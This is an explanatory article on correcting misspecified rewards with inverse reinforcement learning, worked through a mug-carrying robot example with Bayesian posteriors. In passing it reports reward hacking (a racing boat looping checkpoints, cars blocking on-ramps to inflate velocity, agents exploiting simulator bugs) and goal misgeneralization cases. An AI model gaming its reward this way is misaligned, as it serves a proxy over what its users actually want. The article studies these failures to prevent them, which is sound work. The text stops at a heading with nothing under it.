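# Correcting a misspecified reward from human demonstrations when the user's intent is ambiguous

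## What does it mean for a reward to be wrong?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by scoring the results of its actions. A reward function computes the scores, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that earns higher ones. Reward functions are hard to write because a formula short enough to write down usually leaves out something its author cares about, and an agent that optimises hard will tend to exploit the omission. One way to correct the problem is to observe what people do. When a user takes over the task or grabs the robot's arm partway through, their behaviour reveals something about what they wanted, and the agent can try to infer the reward function that explains it.

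### Policies, trajectories and the test for a bad reward

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the state as a summary of everything in the past that matters for later decisions.

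A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, though many versions discount later rewards so that they count for less. A policy's expected return is the average return over the trajectories it produces. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

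Much of the work on learning rewards assumes a simple form for the reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, write the reward of a trajectory ξ as

r(ξ) = w · φ(ξ)

where φ(ξ) is a list of features, meaning measured aspects of the behaviour, and w is a list of weights, one per feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up gives the reward.

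Suppose a robot carries a mug across a room, past a laptop and a vase. Three features describe each possible path: its length, its closeness to the laptop and its closeness to the vase. The designer gave the robot the weights (-1, 0, 0), so each unit of length lowers a path's score by one point and the other two features don't affect it. In scene 1, the laptop and the vase stand together on the direct route. Path A goes straight past them and has features (1, 1, 1). Path B goes around them and has features (2, 0, 0). Path A scores -1 and path B scores -2, so the robot takes path A.

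Whether that is a mistake depends on a reward function the robot cannot see. The intended reward is the one that expresses what the user wants. The proxy reward is the one the agent has. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for when the second is a bad stand-in for the first. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π under the intended reward. The proxy is misspecified in a given environment if

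J(best policy under the proxy) < J(best policy under the intended reward).

Suppose the user's intended weights are (-1, -3, 0), so that passing close to the laptop subtracts three points. Path A now scores -1 - 3 = -4 and path B still scores -2. The proxy fails because it ranks path A highest, even though path B scores higher under the intended weights.

The test compares behaviour, so a proxy can pass even if its weights differ from the intended ones. Weights of (-2, 0, 0) would work for a user whose intended weights are (-1, 0, 0), since the shortest path is always optimal under both. The result also depends on the environment as well as the reward formula. Without the laptop and the vase in the room, the path-length proxy passes, so a designer who tests only in an empty room will see nothing wrong. Only someone who already had the intended reward could compute the right-hand side, so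 the agent needs some other source of evidence.

### Three different faults

Most plainly, a proxy reward is wrong when it omits something or gives it the wrong weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate omission with a robot whose designer wants it to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training environment has no lava, so she doesn't think to penalize it, and the robot later drives straight into some. A common example of bad weighting is a boat in a racing game that circles through checkpoints collecting points and never finishes the race. This kind of exploitation is commonly called reward hacking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute many cases to designers misjudging how small rewards add up over a long run, or mispredicting which actions will earn the most reward (an agent may find a bug in its simulator, for instance). In either case, the proxy gives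 some behavior too much reward. Such a proxy can look sensible beforehand, as in their driving example, where mean velocity seems a fair measure of traffic flow until the cars learn to raise it by blocking the on-ramps.

An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal when the reward is right, which is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported the first demonstrations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is ten points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still handling the enemies and obstacles competently. Running right was never rewarded in itself, but during training it earned the same reward as pursuing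 the coin, and it appears to have been easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. It is less clear here whether the agent made an error, because that depends on whether the designer meant the colour or the shape, and the training had never separated them. Langosco and colleagues note the similarity to learning rewards from behaviour, where the evidence can also leave the true reward undetermined.

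Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning. In their account, an agent misgeneralizes its goal when it keeps the capabilities needed for the intended goal in a new setting, but its behaviour fits a different goal that was also consistent with its training. This excludes agents that merely get stuck or act at random. In one case, they prompted the language model Gopher with ten examples of requesting two unknown values from the user before evaluating an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model output "What's 6?" before answering. Competence can make such failures more harmful than a simple breakdown. In another environment, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong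 order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward. Standing still would usually have earned about zero.

Later work has turned to prevention. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training an agent to maximise average reward over the training environments with training it to minimise worst-case regret, the largest gap between the reward it gets and the reward it could have got. In theory, goal misgeneralization can occur when the first objective is approximately optimised, but not when the second is. In grid-world experiments, the available regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly drawn environments, though they did not always find the policy required by the theory.

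Misspecification and goal misgeneralization need different repairs. If the reward omits the vase, it has to be changed, because more training on it won't teach the robot to take the vase into account. Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is right, and the repair is to train in more varied situations. The two look identical to the user, who sees a capable machine doing the wrong thing. They can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that this happens when people specify a goal imperfectly and the agent then generalizes badly from it.

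The remaining fault can occur without anyone making a mistake. The designer of the mug robot may have built it for bare corridors, wanted short paths and got them, but the buyer keeps a laptop on the table. The proxy passes the test above under the designer's intentions but fails it under the buyer's, because a different person's wishes now define the intended reward. Better engineering would not obviously have helped, since two buyers can want different things from the same robot. Amin, Jiang and Singh study a similar setting, which they call repeated inverse reinforcement learning. An agent performs a sequence of tasks for a human. Whenever it surprises the human by acting worse than the human would have, the human demonstrates what they wanted. The agent tries to keep the number of surprises low.

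### Behaviour as evidence

Three kinds of evidence are most common. A demonstration is a complete example of the task done as the user wants it. A correction is a change the user makes to behaviour that the agent has proposed or begun. A preference is a judgement that one of two trajectories is better.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats preferences, demonstrations and corrections alike as choices from a set of options, where the person tends to choose options with high intended reward. For a preference, the set is explicit and consists of the two trajectories shown. For a demonstration, it is every trajectory the person could have produced. For a correction, it is every push the person could have given the robot's arm. A push has no reward of its own, so the robot first translates it into a trajectory by smoothly bending its planned path to pass through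 the point the person moved the arm to. It can then score this trajectory like any other.

The options a person chooses from determine what their choice can reveal. Jeon and colleagues show this with a small world that contains a rug and a goal. If someone compares a path over the rug with a path round it, and both end at the goal, their answer gives information about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration of the second path also gives information about the goal, because the person could have gone somewhere else. A correction reveals more than the comparison but less than the demonstration, since all the corrected paths still end at the goal. The agent doesn't see the options behind a demonstration or a correction, so it has to assume them, and if it assumes the wrong set, it will draw the wrong lesson from the same behaviour.

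### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour that was presumably good under it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to behaviour. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell published the first algorithms two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng applied IRL, with the linear reward over known features, to learning a task from an expert. Economists had been recovering people's utilities from sequences of decisions since at least Rust's work in 1987, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the standard version of their model and a leading version of IRL are the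 same.

Engineers often have a robot copy a person's actions directly, which is simpler than inferring a reward, but an inferred reward carries over to new situations. Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot learning to cross a city from an expert's routes. A robot that only copies the expert's turns won't know what to do at a junction the expert never visited, but one that has worked out that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route anywhere. However, several reward functions usually explain the same behaviour, which is called reward ambiguity.

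### The Boltzmann model and Bayes' rule

People are not perfect optimisers, so an agent that took every action as exactly optimal would read meaning into slips. The standard allowance for this is the Boltzmann model. It assumes that a person choosing from a set of options picks option c with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

The sum runs over all the options c′ in the set. The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the modelled person picks high-reward behaviour. When two options differ in reward by two points, the person picks the better one half the time at β = 0 (a random choice), about 88% of the time at β = 1, and more than 99% of the time at β = 3. As β grows without limit, the choice becomes a hard constraint that rules out any reward function under which another option would have scored higher.

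With two options and β = 1, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(-d)), where d is the reward of the first option minus the reward of the second. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use for pairwise judgements, as does most work on learning from preferences.

This formula goes back to Luce's 1959 work on choice and can be derived in at least three ways. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person who settles for an option within some margin of the best and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible; a wider margin gives a lower β. Kang gives two more derivations. In the one from economics, each option carries a private bonus or drawback that the observer cannot see, and the person picks the option with the best total. In the one from IRL, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. With matching assumptions, these two predict the same data,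 so behaviour alone cannot distinguish them. This matters when β is called "rationality". *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats the model as a description of someone unable to optimise their true reward, but in the economics derivation the same variation in choices comes from a person who makes no errors.

The model runs from reward to behaviour, and Bayes' rule turns it round:

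P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

P(r) is the prior, the probability the agent gives to reward function r before seeing any evidence. P(c | r), the probability of the observed choice c given r, comes from the Boltzmann model. The agent multiplies the two for each candidate reward function and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior, its updated belief, which shifts toward candidates that made the observed choice more likely. A reward function outside the hypothesis space, the set of all candidates, never receives any probability, regardless of the evidence.

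Ramachandran and Amir introduced the Bayesian version of IRL in 2007 in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that a typical problem contains too little information to determine a single reward, so the agent should keep a probability distribution over rewards. Their method bases the probability of each action on the total reward the person could still collect after taking it, then multiplies these probabilities together. The multiplication assumes that the person follows one fixed policy throughout, which fails for someone still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* addresses this case by letting the person's own estimate of the reward improve over time.

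The calculation is simple when there are only a few candidate rewards. When the weights vary continuously, the rescaling becomes hard to compute. Ramachandran and Amir avoid it with a sampling method that uses only the ratio between the probabilities of two candidates. They also prove that an agent can minimize its expected loss of reward by averaging the candidate rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and following the policy that is optimal for that average.

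### The user shows the robot another path

In scene 1, the user sees the robot set off along path A, stops it, and carries the mug along path B. The proxy cannot easily account for this demonstration, because path B is worse than path A under its weights, (-1, 0, 0). The agent's hypothesis space contains three rival weightings, including the one used above to work through the test.

| Weighting | Path length | Closeness to laptop | Closeness to vase | What the user cares about |
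|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | -1 | 0 | 0 | Short paths only |
| "Laptop" | -1 | -3 | 0 | Short paths, and keeping away from the laptop |
| "Vase" | -1 | 0 | -3 | Short paths, and keeping away from the vase |
| "Both" | -1 | -1.5 | -1.5 | Short paths, and keeping away from either object |

All three rival rewards keep the designer's weight on path length and add a total penalty of three points for closeness to objects. "Laptop" puts the whole penalty on the laptop, "vase" puts it all on the vase, and "both" splits it evenly between them.

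## Why does the same behaviour fit several goals?

Suppose the agent initially gives the proxy and the three rivals a probability of 0.25 each, and sets β to 1. Scene 1 offers only paths A and B, so the probability of the user's choice depends on the difference between their scores.

| Candidate reward | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of choosing B | Posterior after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
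| Proxy | -1 | -2 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Laptop | -4 | -2 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Vase | -4 | -2 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Both | -4 | -2 | 0.88 | 0.30 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. Because the priors are equal, the agent only has to divide each probability of choosing B by their total, 0.27 + 3 × 0.88 = 2.91.

One demonstration doesn't rule out the proxy, since a user with β = 1 who only wanted short paths would still take the longer one about a quarter of the time. Each further demonstration of B multiplies the odds of any rival against the proxy by about 3.3, so the proxy's probability falls below 1% after three demonstrations and below 0.1% after five. The three rivals each approach one third. They all put B two points above A, so they assign the same probability to anything the user could do in this room, including an occasional slip back to path A. More demonstrations therefore can't change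 the rivals' odds relative to each other. If "laptop" started out twice as likely as "vase", it would stay twice as likely.

The table shows only three of infinitely many rivals. Path B is one unit longer than path A and has one less unit of closeness to each object, so choices between them depend only on the length weight minus the laptop weight minus the vase weight. The result is 2 for all three rivals, and also for (-1, -2, -1) and (-4, -6, 0).

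### Moving the vase

In scene 2, the laptop and the vase stand apart. Path C passes the laptop and has features (1, 1, 0), path D passes the vase and has features (1, 0, 1), and path E avoids both and has features (2, 0, 0). The user carries the mug along path D.

| Candidate reward | Score of C | Score of D | Score of E | Probability of choosing D | Posterior after B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
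| Proxy | -1 | -1 | -2 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Laptop | -4 | -1 | -2 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Vase | -1 | -4 | -2 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Both | -2.5 | -2.5 | -2 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

One choice in the new room helps distinguish goals that a thousand choices in the old room could not. The probability of "vase" falls by nine tenths. "Both" keeps more of its probability than one might expect, because under it D is only half a point worse than E, and a user with β = 1 often makes mistakes that small. The proxy's probability recovers slightly, from 0.09 to 0.11, because D is one of its two best paths. If the user chose D again, the probability of "laptop" would rise to about 0.79.

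### Too little data, or too few situations

The agent's doubt about the proxy in scene 1 came from a shortage of data. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) work out how quickly demonstrations remove such doubt when the reward is a weighted sum of features. With n demonstrations, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error. They also prove that no method can do much better when each action has only one possible outcome and the agent's model of the user is right. They measure a mistake in the weights by how much it changes predicted behaviour. Moving a point of penalty from the laptop to the vase in scene 1 therefore counts as no error, because the predicted behaviour stays the same.

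The same behaviour can fit several goals because it has been observed in too few situations. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call this experimental unidentifiability: the observed behaviour is optimal under two different rewards, but some other environment would separate them. In representational unidentifiability, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every environment, so further observation cannot tell them apart.

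### What no behaviour can reveal

The simplest case is a change of units. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding the same amount to the reward of every state, never changes which behaviour is optimal. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states are equivalent to (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), which result from subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. The part about adding assumes that the task never ends. If it ends when the robot arrives, adding a bonus to every step rewards the robot for taking longer.

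For a Boltzmann user, the scale of the reward weights matters because doubling all the weights makes the user's choices more consistent. But halving β at the same time cancels the effect, so an agent that doesn't know β cannot learn the scale either.

A constant reward is harder to rule out. If every state has the same reward, all behaviour is optimal, so no sequence of experiments can exclude it, as Amin and Singh point out. They require an algorithm to find the right reward only when the true one is not constant. That exemption seems fair, since an indifferent person may act exactly as someone with strong preferences would. The Boltzmann model mostly avoids this problem because an indifferent user would choose path B only half the time, so a run of B's counts against indifference.

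The most important case is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It turns a reward function R into another, R′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state, but it must be zero wherever the task ends.

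The added terms cancel along a trajectory. Arriving in a state adds γ times its potential, and leaving it one step later subtracts the potential, discounted by one more factor of γ, so the two amounts are equal. The terms for every state in the middle of the trajectory cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The returns of all trajectories from the same start shift by this same amount, so their order doesn't change. In the Boltzmann formula, the shift multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(−β · Φ(s₀)), so it cancels there too.

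Suppose a reward adds five points whenever the robot enters a doorway and subtracts five whenever it leaves. Ignoring discounting, these terms cancel when the robot passes through. The robot would behave the same without them, so nobody could tell from watching it whether the reward included them.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measure how much freedom this leaves. They study rewards that depend on the state and the action, and a user who maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour (one of the derivations of the Boltzmann formula in the previous section). In a room with 100 positions and four possible moves in each, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The four choice probabilities in each position must sum to one, so knowing the user's policy completely gives only 300 independent numbers and leaves 100 free, one for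 each position. Cao and colleagues show that the free numbers can be the long-run values of the positions, meaning the total the user can expect to collect from there on. For any choice of these values, exactly one reward function produces both the values and the observed policy. Behaviour therefore doesn't reveal how far an action attracts the user for its own sake and how far for what it leads to.

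In this model, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a potential-shaping term. Kang traces this result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work in economics.

Behaviour also reveals little about the rewards in places the user doesn't go. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, distinguish states that nobody could reach from states that the user could have reached but didn't. If the kitchen door is locked, the rewards inside the kitchen can be anything. If the door is open and a perfectly optimal user never goes in, the rewards inside can still vary a great deal, but they can't be high enough to have made going in worthwhile. A Boltzmann user sometimes takes every available action, so with unlimited data only the locked kitchen stays unknown. Unlocking it would help, because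 this limit comes from the environment rather than from behaviour itself.

### What demonstrations and comparisons can identify

Skalse and colleagues ask what an agent could learn about the reward from unlimited evidence of each kind, in one fixed environment, from a user who behaves exactly as the agent assumes. They answer by listing the changes to the reward that would leave the evidence the same.

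| Evidence | Changes to the reward that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy, showing every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann policy | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state; any change to steps that no trajectory can reach |
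| Noisy comparisons of fragments of trajectories | Changes to impossible steps only |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Multiplication by a positive number; changes to impossible steps; in some environments, further changes that keep rewards in the same order |

Of these user policies, the optimal one reveals the least about the user's goal. In the mug example, an optimal user chooses B and then D whether the laptop penalty is three points or three hundred. A Boltzmann user makes bad mistakes less often than slight ones, so the frequency of their mistakes reveals the size of the penalty.

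Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations because a person making a comparison judges what happened, whereas a person giving a demonstration chooses an action whose outcome may depend on chance. Suppose a robot slips one time in ten when it crosses a rug. A penalty of ten points for each slip and a penalty of one point for each crossing both average one point per crossing, so they lead to the same actions. Asking someone to compare a crossing with a slip to one without will distinguish the two penalties, because only the first makes the crossing with a slip worse.

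Skalse and colleagues consider what the agent would know after every possible pair of trajectories had been compared many times. Their result is consistent with Jeon and colleagues' rug example, which contrasts a single demonstration with a single comparison.

Skalse and colleagues' oddest finding is that noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. If a person always picks the better path, we learn only which one is better. If they pick it 88% of the time, under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, we also learn that it is better by two points. Skalse and colleagues caution that this relies heavily on the errors having exactly the Boltzmann form, and on enough repetitions to measure their frequency. The finding is not a reason to make users less reliable, and whether real users err in this pattern is a separate question.

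### Harmless in one room, harmful in the next

The ambiguity matters only if the agent will use the reward in a scene where the rival rewards favour different paths. In scene 1, all three have the same best path, so a robot that will work only in that scene can adopt any of them. In scene 2, the best path is D under "laptop", C under "vase" and E under "both". The agent was equally uncertain before and after the vase moved, but its uncertainty could cause a mistake only after the move.

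Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of evidence determine the reward well enough to compute an optimal policy, provided that the environment stays the same. Error-free comparisons are the exception because they only rank outcomes, and an agent facing uncertain outcomes also needs to know how much better one is than another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes using IRL to imitate a person from using it to learn what the person wants. For imitation, the inferred reward doesn't have to match the person's real aims, as long as it helps with the imitation. A user correcting a robot needs the reward to match their aims, because the robot will have to act in rooms where nobody has shown it anything.

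If the reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches, potential shaping preserves optimal behaviour even when the environment's transition probabilities change, as long as the discount factor and terminal states stay the same. But many algorithms learn a reward that depends only on the state and the action. The shaping term then contains the average potential of the next state, calculated with the old environment's probabilities. Because this average isn't updated when the probabilities change, shaping can alter which behaviour is optimal in the new environment.

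A learned reward of this kind might add five points when the robot tries to move forward from the spot in front of the doorway and subtract five when it tries to move on from the doorway itself. While the door is open, the two cancel. If the door is closed, the robot stays where it is but collects five points each time it pushes forward. It would keep pushing for as long as anyone let it, although its reward fitted the original demonstrations perfectly.

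Making the reward depend on the outcome prevents that failure but allows another. On a polished floor, the robot might slip half the time. The ten-point penalty for a slip then averages five points per crossing, while the one-point penalty for crossing stays at one. Both penalties fitted the behaviour on the rug, but they now differ by a factor of five. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any average values chosen for the actions whose outcome probabilities differ in the new environment, some reward fits the old behaviour and gives every one of those actions its chosen value. Learned rewards may still often work after a move, but when one does, it is because of the assumptions built into the learning method, since the demonstrations alone don't guarantee it.

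For some users, the ambiguity does harm even when the environment stays the same. Potential shaping terms cancel only if each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that people instead discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. This weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person with k = 1 deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of -1, exercising has a reward of -16, and the later benefits have a reward of 30. At the start, the person values the whole plan at -1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they join. Once they are a member, they value exercising at -16 + 30/2 = -1, so they go home without exercising.

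It is hard to define what a user "really" wants if they discount future rewards by anything other than a constant factor per time step. Skalse and Abate show that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) generally cannot recover enough about such a user's reward to find the optimal policy, even when the agent knows exactly how the user discounts.

### Evidence from several environments

Scene 2 helped because it offered different trade-offs. We can use linear algebra to calculate exactly how much the two scenes reveal together. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) defines an identifiable subspace for each environment, made up of the directions in which a change to the weights would change the user's behaviour. The agent can't learn the weights along any other direction from that environment, however many demonstrations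 it collects there.

In scene 1 the subspace has one dimension, the single number computed earlier. In scene 2 it has two, because the three paths have two independent differences. Choices in scene 2 can't reveal a constant added to all three weights, because the features of C, D and E each sum to 2 and every path's score rises equally. The "laptop" weights (-1, -3, 0) therefore predict the same choices there as (0, -2, 1), which describes a user who doesn't mind long paths and enjoys being near the vase. In scene 1, however, the user would choose B with probability 0.88 under the first set of weights and 0.73 under the second. Together, the two scenes cover all three dimensions, so if the agent knew β and saw enough choices in both, it could solve for the three weights exactly.

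*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) approaches the same condition from the teacher's side, proving that what a teacher can convey about a reward depends on the differences in features among the trajectories an environment allows. If these differences don't cover every direction that matters, ambiguity remains even with unlimited, idealised feedback. The paper describes a pair of environments in which one reveals everything the other does and more. A reward learned in the richer environment works in both, but one learned in the poorer environment may not. The mug scenes are not such a pair, because each reveals something the other cannot.

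A cooperative user doesn't help much if the room stays the same. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), which sets out the scheme for minimising a user's surprises, discusses an earlier proposal in which human and agent act together so that the human can resolve the agent's uncertainty. It points out that the reward remains unidentifiable if there is only one task. A user in scene 1 may want to teach the robot about the laptop, but can only demonstrate paths A and B.

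Observing the user in several environments can also expose a shaping term. Cao and colleagues prove that, for rewards depending on state and action, observing the user's policy in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple interpretation of "sufficiently different". Each environment leaves its own family of shaping terms undetermined. Identification fails if a potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same wrong one, which would then fit both policies. In the doorway example, watching the user once with the door shut would expose the five points for pushing forward.

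The number of environments this takes depends on whether the experimenter can design them. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can choose how every action moves the agent between states can learn everything about the reward that can be learned from behaviour, using a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. If the experimenter must choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative environment each time is close to the best possible use of a limited number. Villin and colleagues add guarantees for noisy demonstrations. Their method visits each available environment in turn until its estimate is good enough to show where information is lacking, then requests demonstrations there. After n rounds, the loss from acting on the learned reward is roughly proportional to 1/n, and this rate doesn't depend on the length of the list. In their experiments,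 the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

The method assumes that the agent knows the relevant features and how noisy the user's demonstrations are. It also assumes that rearranging the environment is easy, which is reasonable in a simulator or a robotics laboratory, but a user at home may not want to move the vase to teach the robot.

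Economists often use an assumption in place of a second environment. In the standard one, which Kang describes, the analyst sets the reward of one action in each state to zero. In Rust's model of a manager deciding when to replace bus engines, the known reward is the cost of a new engine, which is specified in the model rather than inferred from the manager's behaviour. Once these rewards are known, the policy determines all the others. Kang calls the assumption a normalisation because it doesn't limit which choices the model can explain, but it can still be false. If the analyst sets the mug robot's reward for waiting to zero in every state, and the user dislikes having it wait beside the laptop, the recovered reward will differ from the intended one by a shaping term, and nobody will notice until the environment changes.

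A machine-learning alternative, adversarial IRL, tries to learn from data how to separate the reward from the shaping term. According to Kang, this removes the shaping ambiguity only if four conditions hold: the reward depends only on the state; actions have deterministic outcomes; the states connect in the right way and the data cover them; and training reaches its exact solution.

### Keeping every reward that fits

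An agent can also keep the whole feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal, instead of choosing one reward. In the mug example, suppose the length weight is fixed at -1, and L and V are the penalties on closeness to the laptop and the vase. Path B is optimal in scene 1 if L + V is at least 1. Path D is optimal in scene 2 if V is no more than 1 and no more than L. Of the four candidates, only "laptop", with L = 3 and V = 0, meets all these conditions. The feasible set also includes rewards beyond those four, such as L = 1 with V = 0.5, which describes a user who minds the vase as well, and L has no upper limit.

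Requiring exact optimality can rule out a user's real goal when the user makes a mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement by giving each demonstrator a declared limit on how far their behaviour may fall short of the best. A reward stays in the set if, under that reward, every demonstrator is within their limit. With a limit of half a point for each choice of path, "both" returns to the set, since D is exactly half a point worse than E under it. The proxy stays out because B is a full point worse than A under it.

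Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator does things no earlier one did, and if their declared limit on how suboptimal they are is small compared with the share of time they spend doing those things. The set can close in on the rewards that make the ideal behaviour optimal even if no demonstrator comes close to that behaviour. This depends more on the demonstrators' variety than on their skill, because under each seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator must do worse than their limit allows.

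Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which two standard approaches, one based on the Boltzmann model and one on rankings, keep a fixed error while the feasible set converges to the right answer. These cases show that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. The feasible-set method also outperformed the baselines in experiments on grid worlds and on fine-tuning a language model. To use it, somebody must know how imperfect each demonstrator is. A limit on that imperfection that is too strict can exclude the intended reward, and a very loose one excludes almost nothing. A posterior accounts for the same slips by making rewards less probable instead of excluding them, leaving "both" at 0.24 and the proxy at 0.11, but it needs a value for β, which may be no easier to obtain.

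The feasible set includes the constant reward whatever the demonstrators do, along with other rewards that barely distinguish good behaviour from bad. Kim and colleagues note that a solver given only the constraints that define this set may return one of these rewards, depending on how it breaks ties. They therefore add requirements to steer it towards a reward that separates the demonstrated behaviour from worse alternatives. That preference cannot come from the demonstrations, so the agent's designer has to choose it or find it in another source of information.

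## What does the faulty reward reveal about the intended one?

The proxy reward also tells the agent something about what its designer wanted, because somebody chose its weights and presumably tried them out. Inverse reward design (IRD), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats a written reward as evidence about the intended one, much as inverse reinforcement learning treats behaviour. The strength of that evidence depends on the situations the designer had in mind. A designer who tested a robot only on grass and dirt has expressed no view about lava, whatever reward the formula gives it.

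Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand language. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. An IRD agent makes a similar inference by considering the other rewards the designer could have written.

### From written weights to a posterior

The method assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour, judged by the intended reward, in the environment they are designing for. The written weights are w̃, and w is a candidate for the intended weights. The agent first works out how a robot following w̃ would behave in the design environment. The average features of that behaviour are φ̃. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the behaviour's average reward under w is w · φ̃.

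The agent then applies the Boltzmann model to the designer, whose options are all the proxies they could have written:

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The posterior is then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

This formula depends on the written weights only through φ̃, so two proxies that produce the same behaviour in the design environment give the same posterior.

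Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ̃′) over every proxy the designer could have written, where φ̃′ is the average features of the behaviour that proxy would produce. It corrects for how high a candidate reward scores behaviour overall. Without it, a reward that penalised nothing would rank above one that penalised path length, because the first gives every behaviour a higher score.

This correction takes a lot of computation. The possible proxies usually form a continuous range, so the sum becomes an integral, and the agent has to solve a planning problem to find the behaviour under each proxy. Ramachandran and Amir's sampling method doesn't avoid this computation. It uses the ratio of two candidates' probabilities, and Z(w) differs between candidates, so it doesn't cancel, which makes the problem what statisticians call doubly intractable.

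Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One draws a finite sample of proxies, plans for each of them and adds up the results. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over the trajectories ξ that are possible in the environment, raised to the power β:

exp(β w · φ̃) / (Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)))^β = [exp(w · φ̃) / Σ exp(w · φ(ξ))]^β

The expression in square brackets is the probability that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with rationality 1 gives a demonstration with features φ̃. Raising it to the power β gives the probability of β such demonstrations, and β is larger when the agent trusts the designer more. The agent can therefore plan with the proxy in the design environment, treat the resulting behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

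### The mug robot's designer

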